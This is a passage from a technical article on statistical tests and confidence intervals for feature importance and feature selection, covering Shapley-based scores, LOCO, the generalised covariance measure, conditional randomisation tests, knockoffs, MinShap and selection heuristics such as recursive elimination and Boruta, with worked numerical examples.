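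A simpler explanation that also fits the numbers is that all the rows in a fold share the same 30 orders, as the paper's formula suggests. The whole analysis would then use only 90 orders. X1 contributes 8.41 when it comes before X2 and 0.76 when it comes after, so its contribution has a standard deviation of about 3.8 across orders. An average over 90 orders would then have a standard error of 0.40, and adding rows would not reduce it. Combined with the reported standard errors, this predicts standard deviations of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.43 for 500, 1,000 and 2,000 rows. The observed values were 0.51, 0.46 and 0.46.

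Gnasso notes that the error from sampling feature orders becomes negligible when there are about as many sampled orders as rows, and found that using 60 orders instead of 30 made no real difference. But that check used independent features, for which the order hardly matters. If the simpler explanation is right, sampling many more orders would fix most of the problem.

Coverage also falls when the assumed dependence between features is wrong. It fell to 0.80 and 0.88 when X1 and X2 had a kind of dependence that a Gaussian copula can't represent.

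The R package *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) computes SAGE with either fill-in rule. It can compute confidence intervals for any of its importance scores by repeatedly splitting the data and retraining, but this is experimental for scores other than permutation importance. Covert and colleagues had proposed intervals specifically for SAGE, based on how much a value varies across the sampled orders. These intervals measure only numerical error, and Burk and colleagues leave them out of their inference methods "because their coverage is unclear". They would like to add more methods, but they think too few coverage studies exist and don't want to give users unvalidated techniques.

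Gnasso presents the new intervals as filling this gap. They do for independent features, but for correlated features a 95% interval contained the true value 46% of the time, so the caution still seems justified there.

### Testing at zero

A confidence interval can be reliable for important features but still be a poor test of whether a feature has any importance. Population Shapley importance can't be negative, so zero is at the edge of its possible range, where the usual normal approximation fails.

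In the one-feature example, suppose X has no effect on Y, and an ordinary regression on n rows gives it a small coefficient b. The estimated mean squared SHAP is about b², and the influence function gives a standard error of about 2|b|/√n. Their ratio is |b|√n/2, half the size of the usual t-statistic for the coefficient. A one-sided 5% test rejects when this ratio exceeds 1.645, so the size of the usual t-statistic would have to exceed 3.29. That happens in about one dataset in 1,000 rather than one in 20. The test makes few false selections but misses many real effects.

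The reported standard error can also be too small. Williamson and Feng warn that for a feature with no importance, the first term of their variance disappears and the second shrinks as the analyst samples more coalitions. The test can then fail to control type I errors.

Splitting the data keeps the standard error from collapsing to zero when a feature's importance is zero. The analyst uses one part to estimate the feature's importance plus the baseline accuracy, which is the accuracy without any features, and the other part to estimate the baseline accuracy alone. The difference between the two estimates is the estimated importance, and its variance is the sum of their variances. This extra noise reduces power. The analyst also chooses a small threshold δ and tests whether the importance exceeds it, so the null hypothesis covers everything from 0 to δ.

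Whitehouse and colleagues instead set a minimum for the estimated variance. This keeps the interval valid for an irrelevant feature, but the analyst has to choose the minimum. With a minimum variance of 1 and 400 rows, the interval extends at least 0.098 on either side of the estimate, so the method can't distinguish a score of 0.08 from zero. Whitehouse and colleagues leave a proper test of feature relevance to future work. Gnasso also acknowledges the problem and relies on the simulated 5% rejection rate.

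In *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability*, Zhang and Gao (2026) face the same difficulty with measures of how much each variable causes an outcome. They show that zero importance on their measures is equivalent to Fisher's sharp null hypothesis, that the variable has no effect on any individual. Under this hypothesis, randomly reassigning the variable's values would leave every outcome unchanged. A researcher can therefore recompute the importance measure for many random reassignments and see how large it gets by chance, without a normal approximation. This requires knowing how the values were assigned, as in a randomised experiment, and few datasets used for feature selection meet this condition.

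### Accounting for the selection of the top features

All of these tests assume that the analyst chose the feature before looking at the data. Most people instead test the features that scored highest. If 100 features are irrelevant and independent, an ordinary 5% test of the highest-scoring one rejects the null hypothesis in more than 99% of datasets.

Selective inference corrects for this by comparing the result only with datasets that would have led to the same selection. Suppose the highest of the 100 features has a z-score of 2.8 and the runner-up has 2.5. The ordinary p-value for the top feature is 0.005. But the feature could only have come first with a z-score beyond 2.5 in either direction, which has a probability of 0.012 under the null hypothesis. The p-value corrected for selection is therefore 0.005/0.012, or about 0.41, which is not significant.

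In *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models*, Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues apply this idea to a score similar to SAGE. For every coalition, they fit a regression built from bell-shaped curves, with a penalty on large coefficients. A feature's contribution to a coalition is how much adding it reduces the penalised loss, and its score is the Shapley-weighted average of these contributions. They keep the k highest-scoring features and then test them.

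The null hypothesis is that, if the outcomes contained no noise, the feature would not reduce the penalised loss in any coalition of the *other selected features*. The test works as follows:

1. Find the part of the outcome data that could reflect a contribution from the feature, and measure its length in units of the noise. If the null hypothesis is true and nobody has selected anything, this length follows a chi distribution, which is the distribution of the length of a vector of independent standard normal numbers.
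2. Keep everything else about the outcomes fixed and vary only this length. Record the lengths for which the method would still select the same features and the same penalty. Each comparison between two scores is a quadratic inequality in the length, so the program can solve for the allowed range exactly.
3. Restrict the chi distribution to the allowed range. The p-value is the probability, within that range, of a length at least as great as the observed one.

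This truncated chi test has an exact error rate even in small samples, while the intervals for the other three Shapley scores rely on large samples. But the test needs stronger assumptions. It treats the feature values as fixed and only the outcomes as random, and it requires independent Gaussian noise with known variance.

In simulations with ten irrelevant features, of which the method selected two, the test rejected the null hypothesis between 4.6% and 5.2% of the time. An ordinary test that did not account for the selection rejected it between 14% and 26% of the time. A test with a Bonferroni correction for all 1,530 combinations of penalty, selected pair and tested feature almost never rejected it.

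The results on eight real datasets are harder to interpret. With 60 rows of data on concrete strength, the selective test rejected the null hypothesis in 61% of subsamples, compared with 40% for the Bonferroni correction. Shida and colleagues count every rejection as a success because they assume that every selected feature is relevant, but one of the datasets includes an index column among its features. They also set the noise variance to 1 instead of estimating it.

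The method requires evaluating every coalition of features, so it is practical only when there are few. The error rate also applies to one selected feature at a time, so an analyst who reports several needs a further correction.

The paper's appendix describes a more serious limitation for feature selection. If the method selects two features, represents each by a single curve, and the curves have any correlation in the sample, then both features have the same null hypothesis and the truncated chi test gives them the same p-value. In the three-feature example, with the top two features selected, X1 and X2 would therefore be equally significant. X3 would have no p-value, because the ranking had already excluded it.

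### What rejecting the null hypothesis shows

Gnasso ran the conditional and interventional versions of the test on the three-feature example with two noise features added. The function is 2·x1 + x3, and X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.8. Each of the 60 runs had 500 rows.

| Feature | True importance, conditional | Interval excludes zero | True importance, interventional | Interval excludes zero |
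|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 2.72 | 100% | 4 | 100% |
| X2 | 1.28 | 100% | 0 | 5% |
| X3 | 1.00 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| X4 (noise) | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| X5 (noise) | 0 | 2% | 0 | 2% |

The conditional interval for X2 excluded zero in all 60 runs, even though the function never uses X2. The interventional interval excluded zero in only 5% of runs. Both results are correct for the quantity being tested, since X2 has a conditional importance of 1.28 and an interventional importance of zero. The conditional interval had coverage of only 0.70 for X2, but 1.28 is so far from zero that this did not affect the test.

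A feature's conditional Shapley importance is zero only if the feature helps in no coalition. Helping in one coalition is enough to reject the hypothesis of zero importance, and X2 helps whenever X1 is absent. A significant result for X2 therefore doesn't show that X2 adds anything to X1 and X3. As a test of the null hypothesis that X2 adds nothing to them, the conditional version had a type I error rate of 100% in this simulation.

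Williamson and Feng's test has the same null hypothesis for the best possible model, and the same limitation. (Gnasso describes their method as closer to the interventional version. But it retrains a model for every coalition, so with squared error it measures the conditional quantity.)

In practice, almost every feature can be significant. Gnasso applied the conditional method to 800 rows of data on concrete strength and 2,000 rows on California house prices. After a Bonferroni correction, all eight features in each dataset were significant. The housing features include the number of rooms, bedrooms, people and households, which probably contain much of the same information. The tests give no reason to drop any of these four features, but they also don't show that a model needs them all.

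The interventional null hypothesis is closer to what the analyst wants to know, at least for the true regression function. Whitehouse and colleagues assume that every hybrid row can occur in the population. Under that assumption, the theorem of Bhattacharjee and colleagues implies that the mean absolute SHAP is zero only when the expected outcome doesn't depend on the feature once the others are known. Rejecting the hypothesis would then show that the feature improves the best possible prediction. But the normal approximation fails at zero, and strongly correlated features violate the assumption about the weights. Gnasso's 5% result avoids these difficulties because the simulation supplied the exact function. If the analyst tested a trained random forest instead, the test could correctly find nonzero credit for X2 that comes from the forest's predictions on impossible rows.

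A conditional Shapley interval is more useful for removing a feature than for keeping one. If every coalition uses its best possible model, adding a feature never makes a negative contribution. With d features, the Shapley formula gives a weight of 1/d to the contribution a feature makes when it joins all the others, so the loss from dropping it can't exceed d times its Shapley importance. If there are ten features and the upper end of a valid interval is 0.002 on the R² scale, dropping that feature lowers the best achievable R² by at most 0.02. For X2 in the three-feature example, the same calculation gives a limit of 3 × 1.28 = 3.84, although the true loss is zero.

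An analyst can also drop together all the features whose Shapley importance is exactly zero, because none of them adds anything to any coalition. Dropping features together isn't safe when they only lack conditional relevance, as with two copies of the same column. A high p-value doesn't establish that a feature's Shapley importance is zero, so an analyst who wants to drop it for that reason should check the upper end of its confidence interval.

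## Testing conditional relevance directly

A direct test needs the null hypothesis that Y is independent of X_j given all the other features. If this is true, dropping X_j is safe as long as every other feature is kept. In the three-feature example, the null hypothesis is true for X2 and false for X1 and X3, so a valid 5% test should reject it for X2 in only one dataset in 20. But Gnasso's conditional Shapley interval excluded zero for X2 in all 60 runs.

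### Why every test needs an assumption

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that no conditional independence test can work for every continuous distribution. If a test rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time whatever the distribution, then at any sample size it also rejects a false one at most 5% of the time, which is no better than rejecting at random one time in 20.

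The proof works by encoding the tested feature in another feature. Suppose X_j matters, and a row has X_j = 0.62 and another feature Z = 0.4137. We write the digits of X_j after those of Z, far enough along to barely change its value, so that Z becomes 0.41370062. X_j can now be read from Z, so it no longer adds any information and the null hypothesis is true. But the numbers in the table have hardly changed, so the test rejects about as often as before. If it rejected the null hypothesis 80% of the time when the hypothesis was false, it still rejects nearly 80% of the time now that the hypothesis is true.

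Marginal relevance doesn't have this problem, because the analyst can shuffle the outcome column to see what chance alone would produce. Conditional relevance is also easy to test if the other features take only a few values. For example, if the only other feature is sex, the analyst can test men and women separately and combine the results. The theorem applies when the features held fixed are continuous.

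In real data, one feature is not encoded in the eighth decimal place of another, so it is reasonable to rule out such cases by assumption. Some of the methods below assume that a model can learn the outcome well from the other features, and others assume that the analyst knows how the features depend on each other.

Standard p-values can be too small even when the model of the outcome is correct. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) simulated logistic regressions with 500 rows and 200 features. The p-value for an irrelevant feature fell below 0.05 in 17% to 19% of datasets, and below 0.001 up to 23 times as often as it should have. The formula behind these p-values assumes far more rows than features.

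### Refitting without the feature

LOCO, the accuracy lost by refitting without a feature, is 1.44 for X1, 0 for X2 and 1 for X3. The analyst can estimate it by cross-fitting:

1. For each of five blocks of rows, train two models on the other four blocks, one with all the features and one without X_j.
2. For every row in the block, subtract the squared error of the full model from that of the reduced model.
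3. Average these differences over all n rows. The standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n.

Verdinelli and Wasserman average the squared gap between the two models' predictions instead. Both versions estimate the same population quantity, but Reyero Lobo and colleagues note that only the loss-based version is efficient without a further correction.

As with Shapley importance, the normal approximation breaks down when the true LOCO is zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman describe an interval that is valid near zero and also as short as it could be as an unsolved problem. Their own remedy is to extend the interval on both sides by the standard deviation of Y divided by √n. With 400 rows and noise of variance 1, this adds 0.12 on each side in the three-feature example. X1 and X3 would still stand out, but an independent feature with a coefficient of 0.1 has a LOCO of only 0.01 and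 would almost never be detected. The ordinary t-test in a linear regression would find it in about half of datasets. (The extension is also in units of Y while LOCO is in squared units, so the result can depend on whether someone records Y in grams or kilograms.)

To avoid standard errors, the analyst can instead split the data into six parts, estimate LOCO separately in each, and report the range from the smallest estimate to the largest. This range misses the true value only if all six estimates err in the same direction. If each is equally likely to be too high or too low, that happens with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Verdinelli and Wasserman widen this interval too, to keep it reliable when the true value is near zero.

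Lei and colleagues proposed a simpler test, which Burk and colleagues include in their software. It tests whether the typical increase in absolute error on a held-out row is above zero. The test treats the two trained models as fixed, so its null hypothesis is about those models.

All these versions assume that the models predict nearly as well as possible. Suppose Y = X1² + noise and X2 = X1² + separate noise, where X1 and both noise terms are standard normal. X2 adds no information about Y once X1 is known. But a linear regression on X1 explains none of the variance of Y, because Y has the same average at X1 and −X1. Adding X2 raises the share explained to 44%, so X2 would be significant under LOCO in almost any dataset of reasonable size.

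A flexible model can have the opposite problem. Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated a linear outcome with 21 correlated features and used random forests to estimate LOCO. They scaled LOCO so that its correct value didn't depend on the correlation, but the estimates still fell towards zero as the correlation rose. Fitting a linear regression first, then a random forest to its residuals, largely solved this.

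### Correlating the residuals

Shah and Peters propose a test that needs two regressions and no refitted copy of the full model. They call its statistic the generalised covariance measure:

1. Predict X_j from the other features and keep the residuals (actual minus predicted values).
2. Predict Y from the other features and keep the residuals.
3. Multiply the two residuals in each row to get R.
4. Compute T = √n × (mean of R) / (standard deviation of R), and reject at the 5% level if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

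If X_j adds nothing, the part of X_j that the other features don't explain is uncorrelated with the part of Y that they don't explain, and R averages zero. In the three-feature example with 100 rows and noise of variance 1, T averages about 6 for X1 and X3, and 0 for X2.

The test assumes that both regressions are fairly accurate. An error in one regression does little harm by itself, because the bias in R comes from the product of the two errors. Shah and Peters require the product of the two mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n. With 10,000 rows, mean squared errors well below 0.01 in each regression would be enough. Two linear regressions would fail in the example with X1², because both sets of residuals would still contain X1². Unlike most users of LOCO, Shah and Peters usually recommend fitting the regressions on the same rows as the test, because prediction errors are larger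 on new rows.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the products matters too. Suppose X_j and Y are both equal to Z times separate standard normal noise. They are independent given Z, but both vary more when Z is far from zero. T has the right spread in this case, but an ordinary test of partial correlation uses the standard deviations of the two residuals separately, and in large samples it would wrongly reject about 26% of the time at the 5% level. Testing whether the residuals are independent, rather than uncorrelated, would also lead to wrong rejections, because large residuals in X_j and Y tend to occur in the same rows.

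The test can miss a relevant feature whose effect cancels out on average. In the exclusive-or, the first coin raises Y when the second shows 0 and lowers it when the second shows 1, so R averages zero for both coins. An effect through the square of a symmetric feature also cancels. The analyst can look for such effects by also testing transformed columns, such as X_j² or the product of X_j and another feature, chosen without looking at the data. This only helps if one of the chosen columns captures the effect. To combine the tests, Shah and Peters compare the largest T in absolute value with the largest of a set of simulated normal variables with the same correlations.

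### Redrawing the feature

The conditional randomisation test of Candès and colleagues needs no assumption about how Y depends on the features. It requires the distribution of X_j given the other features instead. The analyst computes any importance score for X_j, then replaces the column with random draws from this distribution, made without looking at Y, and computes the score again. After K replacements, the p-value is

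p = (1 + number of replacements that score at least as high as the real column) / (K + 1)

If X_j adds no information beyond the other features, the real column is one more draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to take any rank. The p-value is therefore valid at any sample size and for any score.

This makes even a misleading score safe to use. X2 has a Shapley importance of 1.28, and so do its replacements, which are drawn as 0.8·X1 plus noise of variance 0.36. The real X1 has an importance of 2.72, while its replacements score 0.82, because they contain only the information about X1 that X2 already provides. In the example with X1², a linear regression gives X2 a misleadingly large score, but X2's replacements get equally large scores.

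The test goes wrong if the analyst redraws the feature from the wrong distribution. Suppose the analyst of the three-feature example thinks that the correlation between X1 and X2 is 0.7 instead of 0.8, and uses the size of X2's regression coefficient as the score. The replacements then vary too much independently of X1, which makes their coefficients too small. A 5% test of X2 rejects about 10% of the time, and collecting more rows doesn't help. (The t-statistic would be a better score, since the error cancels out of it in this case.)

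The test can also take a lot of computing time. With K replacements per feature, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), so testing 50 features at the 5% level with a Bonferroni correction takes at least 999 replacements per feature. If the score requires retraining the model each time, that is almost 50,000 training runs. A faster version, the holdout randomisation test, trains the model once and recomputes only its loss on held-out rows.

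Conditional feature importance also uses a single trained model. It replaces X_j in held-out rows with a draw from its distribution given the other features, then measures how much the loss rises. Permutation importance shuffles the column instead, which can create impossible rows. Watson and Wright (2021) turned conditional feature importance into a test. Burk and colleagues provide two forms of this test, one of them for data with both numerical and categorical features.

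If the null hypothesis is true, the real value and the redrawn value are interchangeable, so the loss in each row is as likely to fall as to rise. If the loss rose in 65 of 100 held-out rows and fell in the other 35, that would be strong evidence against the null hypothesis. The analyst can use these counts alone (the sign test) or also consider the sizes of the changes (the Wilcoxon test).

Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that, for squared error and the best possible model, conditional feature importance is twice LOCO. In the three-feature example it is 2.88, 0 and 2. Refitting and redrawing therefore estimate the same quantity, apart from the factor of two. Redrawing has an extra safeguard, because the estimated importance of an irrelevant feature goes to zero if *either* the model or the distribution of X_j is right. For example, if the model ignores X2, a badly drawn X2 can't change its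 predictions. Reyero Lobo and colleagues know of no fully valid test for permutation importance, and they cite work showing that a t-test on it has too many false positives, particularly when features are highly correlated.

### Knockoffs

Testing many features one at a time produces many p-values, which must be corrected for multiple testing. Candès and colleagues devised model-X knockoffs, a method that selects a whole set of features and limits the false discovery rate without using p-values. A false discovery here is the selection of a null feature, one that adds no information about Y beyond what the other features provide.

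The analyst creates an artificial copy, or knockoff, of every feature. Swapping any features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of the features and knockoffs unchanged. If X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.8, then so do X1 and the knockoff of X2. The analyst makes the knockoffs without looking at Y, so they add no information about it.

The next step is to train one model on the features and knockoffs together and compute an importance score for every column. For each feature, let

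W = score of the feature − score of its knockoff

A relevant feature should usually score higher than its knockoff, which gives it a large positive W. For a null feature, the two columns are interchangeable, so W is positive or negative with equal probability. Candès and colleagues prove that, for null features, the signs of W behave like independent coin tosses, whatever the sizes of the W values. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many null features have large positive ones.

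Suppose ten features have the W values 9.1, 7.4, 6.0, 5.2, 4.8, −3.9, 3.1, −2.0, 1.2 and −0.7, and the analyst allows a false discovery rate of q = 0.2. The rule is to find the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and to select every feature with W of at least t.

| Threshold t | Features with W ≥ t | Features with W ≤ −t | Ratio |
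|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4.8 | 5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3.9 | 5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 3.1 | 6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2.0 | 6 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 7 | 2 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 0.57 |

Only 4.8 satisfies the condition, so the analyst selects the first five features.

Without the added 1, the ratio at 3.1 would be 1/6, and the rule would select six features. But if every feature were null, the W with the largest absolute value would be positive half the time, and the rule would then select at least one feature, with every selection false. Candès and colleagues show that this looser rule controls only a modified rate, which divides the number of false selections by the total number of selections plus 1/q. In this example, the divisor is 11 instead of 6.

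The added 1 is a drawback when few features matter. At q = 0.2, the rule selects either at least five features or none, and at q = 0.1 the minimum is ten, so it could never select anything in the three-feature example, however many rows the analyst had. Knockoffs are designed for problems with hundreds or thousands of candidate features, such as those in genetics. Candès and colleagues applied them to data from a Crohn's disease study and made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis had.

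As in the conditional randomisation test, the guarantee assumes that the analyst knows the distribution of the features but assumes nothing about the outcome. Candès and colleagues think this is reasonable when researchers control the features in an experiment, or when they have many additional rows without outcomes. In practice, analysts often use knockoffs that match only the features' means and covariances. These are exact for normally distributed features and approximate otherwise. Candès and colleagues ran simulations suggesting that the method tolerates moderate errors in the assumed distribution, but they describe this evidence as preliminary.

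### Mean absolute SHAP as the knockoff score

The scores used in W don't need a statistical theory. Candès and colleagues require only that swapping a feature with its knockoff swaps their scores, which changes the sign of W, and they mention random forest importance as an option. Mean absolute SHAP also meets this requirement. To get W, the analyst trains a model on all the features and knockoffs, computes the mean absolute SHAP value of every column, and subtracts each knockoff's value from its feature's.

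A valid test can use a descriptive score in this way. X2 may get undeserved credit from a random forest's predictions on impossible rows, but its knockoff is just as likely to get that credit. The knockoffs control the error rate, so the quality of the SHAP values affects only the test's power.

This works only if the whole procedure treats a feature and its knockoff alike. An analyst could break the symmetry by accident in several ways:

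- tuning the model on the original features before adding the knockoffs
- using the outcome to discard weak features, then making knockoffs for the rest and testing them on the same rows
- listing all the original features first when the software resolves ties between equally good splits in favour of earlier columns

Putting each feature and its knockoff in random order prevents the last of these.

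The fill-in rule can affect power. If the model is accurate and does not use the knockoffs, interventional fill-in gives them no credit. Conditional fill-in still gives a knockoff some of the credit for any relevant feature it is correlated with, which makes W smaller. Interventional fill-in is probably the better choice here, although its scores are less trustworthy on their own.

### Testing one prediction with SHAP-XRT

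*SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) connects individual SHAP values to a version of the conditional randomisation test. The test takes a fixed model that outputs a probability, one row of data, a feature j and a coalition C of other features. The null hypothesis is that once the features in C are known, learning j's value in this row doesn't change the distribution of the model's prediction.

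The test fills in the absent features conditionally. It makes one prediction with C and j known, then K predictions with only C known. The p-value is again (1 + the number of the K predictions at least as high as the first prediction) / (K + 1). A small p-value means that feature j's value pushes the prediction unusually high.

Let γ be the feature's expected added contribution to C, which is one term of its SHAP value. For large K, Teneggi and colleagues prove that

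- the expected p-value is at most 1 − γ
- if γ is negative, the expected p-value is at least γ²

The expected p-value is guaranteed to be below 0.05 only if the feature raises the predicted probability by more than 0.95. A contribution below about −0.22 guarantees an expected p-value above 0.05. Most contributions lie between these limits, where the bounds don't show whether the expected p-value is above or below 0.05.

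Teneggi and colleagues also combine the tests for all coalitions into one. Its null hypothesis is that the feature makes no difference to any coalition, and its expected p-value is at most 2(1 − φ) for large K, where φ is the SHAP value. They motivate their work with a patient whose SHAP values are 0.35 for weight, 0.30 for age, 0.20 for height and 0.15 for blood pressure, and ask which of these a clinician should report. The bound doesn't help with this choice, because even for weight it is 2 × 0.65 = 1.3, and p-values can't exceed 1. It falls to 0.05 only when a SHAP value reaches 0.975.

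A final result applies to each coalition separately, including the one with all the other features. It is informative only if φ differs from 1 by less than the smallest weight in the Shapley formula, which is about 4 in 10 billion for 30 features.

The test is valid, but its hypothesis is about one prediction of one model. In the three-feature setting, the combined null hypothesis for X2 would still be false for a model that ignores X2, because learning X2 changes what we expect X1 to be. Even when C contains all the other features, a feature that the model relies on can get a p-value near 0.5 if its value in this row is typical. The bounds, which Teneggi and colleagues present as a way to understand Shapley values, are of little use for selecting features.

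### Replacing the average with the minimum

Zheng and Raskutti's MinShap is a more direct attempt to turn Shapley values into a selection method. It scores a feature by its smallest added contribution. Under its assumptions, this minimum is zero exactly when the feature adds nothing to the full set of other features, so MinShap has the same null hypothesis as LOCO.

The algorithm adds the features in K random orders and retrains the model at each step. It selects a feature if the feature's smallest estimated contribution exceeds a threshold, about 2.45 standard errors for a 5% error rate. A variant called Max-p computes a p-value for every order and selects the feature if the largest p-value is below 0.05. Zheng and Raskutti prove that both methods control the type I error for each feature separately, provided K is large enough compared with the number of relevant features.

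The proof does not account for the chance that none of the sampled orders reveals the redundancy. If a feature is redundant only once eight others are known, it comes after all eight in one of every nine orders on average. The chance that this never happens is 15% with 16 sampled orders and 0.3% with 50. The feature may then look useful in every sampled order. The p-values in Max-p also rely on a normal approximation that is doubtful for contributions of exactly zero.

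Zheng and Raskutti compared the methods in four simulated settings with 20 features, 3,000 rows and boosted trees. LOCO selected too many irrelevant features and the generalised covariance measure missed too many relevant ones, while MinShap was more accurate than both. MinShap was also more consistent than LOCO, with an average overlap of 0.78 to 0.98 between the features selected in two runs, compared with 0.67 to 0.74.

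These results are less impressive than they look. In three of the four settings, the only correlations were between features that both affected the outcome, so the simulations barely tested whether MinShap can reject a redundant proxy like X2. LOCO did about as well as MinShap in three settings when the researchers ran it on many subsamples and kept the features it selected most often, although this took much longer. With small samples, MinShap missed many relevant features and did worse than either competitor.

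It may have missed some in real data too. The table gives the results for California house prices, a dataset with eight features.

| Method | Features kept, boosted trees | Squared error | Features kept, random forest | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinShap | 4 | 0.328 | 3 | 0.346 |
| LOCO | 7 | 0.326 | 7 | 0.320 |
| Generalised covariance measure | 7 | 0.326 | 7 | 0.316 |

With boosted trees, MinShap dropped three more features than the other methods, and its error was barely higher. With a random forest, its smaller selection gave an error 9% higher than the generalised covariance measure's selection did.

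### When the minimum is wrong

MinShap relies on null monotonicity, which means that a feature that adds nothing to one coalition adds nothing to any larger one. The exclusive-or violates this condition. Zheng and Raskutti claim that null monotonicity follows from faithfulness (the data contain no coincidental independences) and the assumption that Y causes none of the features.

That claim is too strong. Consider the diagram

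X_j → X_k ← X_l → Y

where X_j and X_l both affect X_k, and X_l also affects Y. For example, let X_j and X_l be independent, X_k = X_j + X_l + noise and Y = X_l + noise, with every independent term standard normal. The contributions of X_j to the variance explained are:

| Features already known | Added by X_j |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| X_k | 0.17 |
| X_l | 0 |
| X_k and X_l | 0 |

X_j is useless alone, but it helps once X_k is known, because subtracting X_j from X_k gives a better estimate of X_l. Both assumptions hold, yet null monotonicity fails. The published proof doesn't cover this case because it includes only common effects of X_j and Y itself.

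MinShap relies on only part of the claim, that if X_j adds nothing to one coalition, it adds nothing to the coalition of *all* the other features. This is true if the dataset also includes every common cause of the variables. Under faithfulness, a direct cause of Y adds something to every coalition, so a feature that adds nothing to some coalition can't be a direct cause. All the direct causes of Y are then among the other features, and once those are known, X_j can't add anything unless Y affects it. In the table, X_j indeed adds nothing to X_k and X_l together.

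If the dataset does not include X_l, X_j can contribute only 0, when no other feature is known, or 0.17, when X_k is known. X_j is conditionally relevant, but MinShap discards it because its minimum contribution is zero. This is a serious restriction, because medical datasets rarely record every common cause. LOCO would keep X_j, because it measures only what a feature adds to all the others.

### Strong correlation and groups of features

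Every valid test of conditional relevance loses power when the other features nearly determine the one being tested. The table shows the power of a 5% test of X1 at different correlations between X1 and X2 in the three-feature example, with 100 rows and noise of variance 1. The test uses the generalised covariance measure with perfect regressions. The last column gives the correlation between X1 and its knockoff in the standard construction.

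| Correlation of X1 and X2 | LOCO of X1 | Approximate power | Correlation of X1 with its knockoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.44 | over 99% | 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 75% | 0.98 |
| 0.999 | 0.008 | 14% | 0.998 |

Knockoffs lose power here because they have to preserve the correlation between X1 and X2, so the knockoff of X1 resembles X1. The model can then hardly distinguish the two, and W is close to zero. A better test would not help much, because X1 and X2 differ enough to show which one matters in only a few rows of the data.

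The remedy is to test correlated features as a group. The null hypothesis is then that Y is independent of the whole group given the other features. Removing X1 and X2 together lowers the explained variance from 5 to 1, so the group has a LOCO of 4 whatever the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.999 and 100 rows, the generalised covariance measure gives X1 an average T of 0.9 when X2 and X3 are held fixed, but about 6.7 when only X3 is held fixed. To test the group, the analyst takes the largest T among its members and compares it with simulated values, as with transformed columns. In a conditional randomisation test, the analyst redraws the group's columns together.

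When the groups aren't obvious, Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one feature, adding the feature most correlated with the group, recomputing LOCO, and repeating. Starting from X1 in the three-feature example, LOCO rises from 1.44 to 4 when X2 joins and to 5 when X3 joins. A large jump when a highly correlated feature joins suggests that the two could substitute for each other. If the analyst picks a group because of such a jump, its p-value needs to be computed on fresh data or corrected for the selection.

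A significant group contains information that the features outside it lack, but the test doesn't identify which member provides it. If X1 and X2 are nearly identical, the analyst can reasonably keep the cheaper one and check the accuracy. Error rates also have to refer to groups. Candès and colleagues discuss geneticists who test individual genetic variants but treat each discovery as evidence about the surrounding region. Ten selected variants may all lie in one region, so a false discovery rate of 10% among variants doesn't mean 10% of the reported regions are false.

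## Making the selection and checking it

Analysts commonly turn a ranking into a selection by keeping a fixed number of top features, keeping every feature above a threshold, repeatedly removing the weakest feature, or keeping the features that outscore shuffled copies of the features. None of these methods checks whether a feature adds anything to the others.

### Fixed numbers and thresholds

Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a study of physiological age that picked out the top 20 of 48 variables by mean absolute SHAP, and a study of wastewater treatment that took the top 4 of 32. Scientists mostly use such cuts to choose features for closer analysis, though, and are careful about deleting the rest.

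Keeping the top k features controls only the size of the set. In *ShadowVIMP*, Müller, Hornung and colleagues (2026) describe a search for Alzheimer's biomarkers that kept the 15 with the highest random forest importance. They point out that such a rule always selects something, even if no feature is related to the outcome. The rule makes sense when the budget is fixed, for example when a clinic can afford five tests, but even then the top k features may not be the best set of k, as the three-feature example showed for k = 2.

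A threshold lets the number of selected features vary, but someone has to choose the threshold. One study in the list predicted alcohol misuse from brain images and treated a feature as most significant if its mean absolute SHAP was at least twice the average over all features. Under this rule, whether a feature qualifies depends on how many irrelevant columns the dataset contains. The Shapley importances in the three-feature example are 2.72, 1.28 and 1.00. Their average is 1.67, so the cutoff is 3.33 and no feature qualifies. If we add two irrelevant columns that score zero, the average falls to 1 and X1 qualifies. With seven such columns, the average falls to 0.5 and all three features qualify.

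A threshold can also discard important information when features are duplicated. Suppose a dataset contains X3 and ten identical copies of X1. The copies share a total importance of 4, so each scores 0.4, while X3 scores 1. A threshold of 0.5 removes all ten copies at once, which loses 4 of the 5 units of variance that the features explain.

### Recursive elimination

Recursive feature elimination trains a model, removes the feature with the lowest score, retrains, and repeats until a chosen number of features remains or accuracy starts to fall. With SHAP, the score is usually the mean absolute SHAP value.

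Retraining after removing a feature redistributes its credit among the remaining features. In the dataset with ten copies of X1, removing one copy raises the score of each remaining copy from 0.40 to 0.44, and removing a second raises it to 0.50. An analyst who stops when every score has reached 0.5 keeps eight copies and X3, a set that is redundant but contains all the information.

However, recursion doesn't fix a score that gives credit to redundant features. In the three-feature example, X3 has the lowest Shapley importance, so elimination removes it first and leaves X1 and X2. If the dataset also contains an exact copy of X1, elimination removes X2 first. X1 and its copy then score 2 each and X3 scores 1, so elimination removes X3 next and leaves two copies of the same column. Elimination by LOCO avoids both mistakes because a redundant feature scores zero as long as its substitute is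 in the model.

### Boruta with SHAP scores

Boruta is a selection method that compares every feature with columns that can't be informative. Its makers designed it for random forests, and several packages now run it with mean absolute SHAP as the score. *Embedded all relevant feature selection with Random Ferns* (2016) describes the steps:

1. Copy every column and shuffle the values within each copy. These copies are the shadow features.
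2. Train a model on the real and shadow features together, and compute a score for every column.
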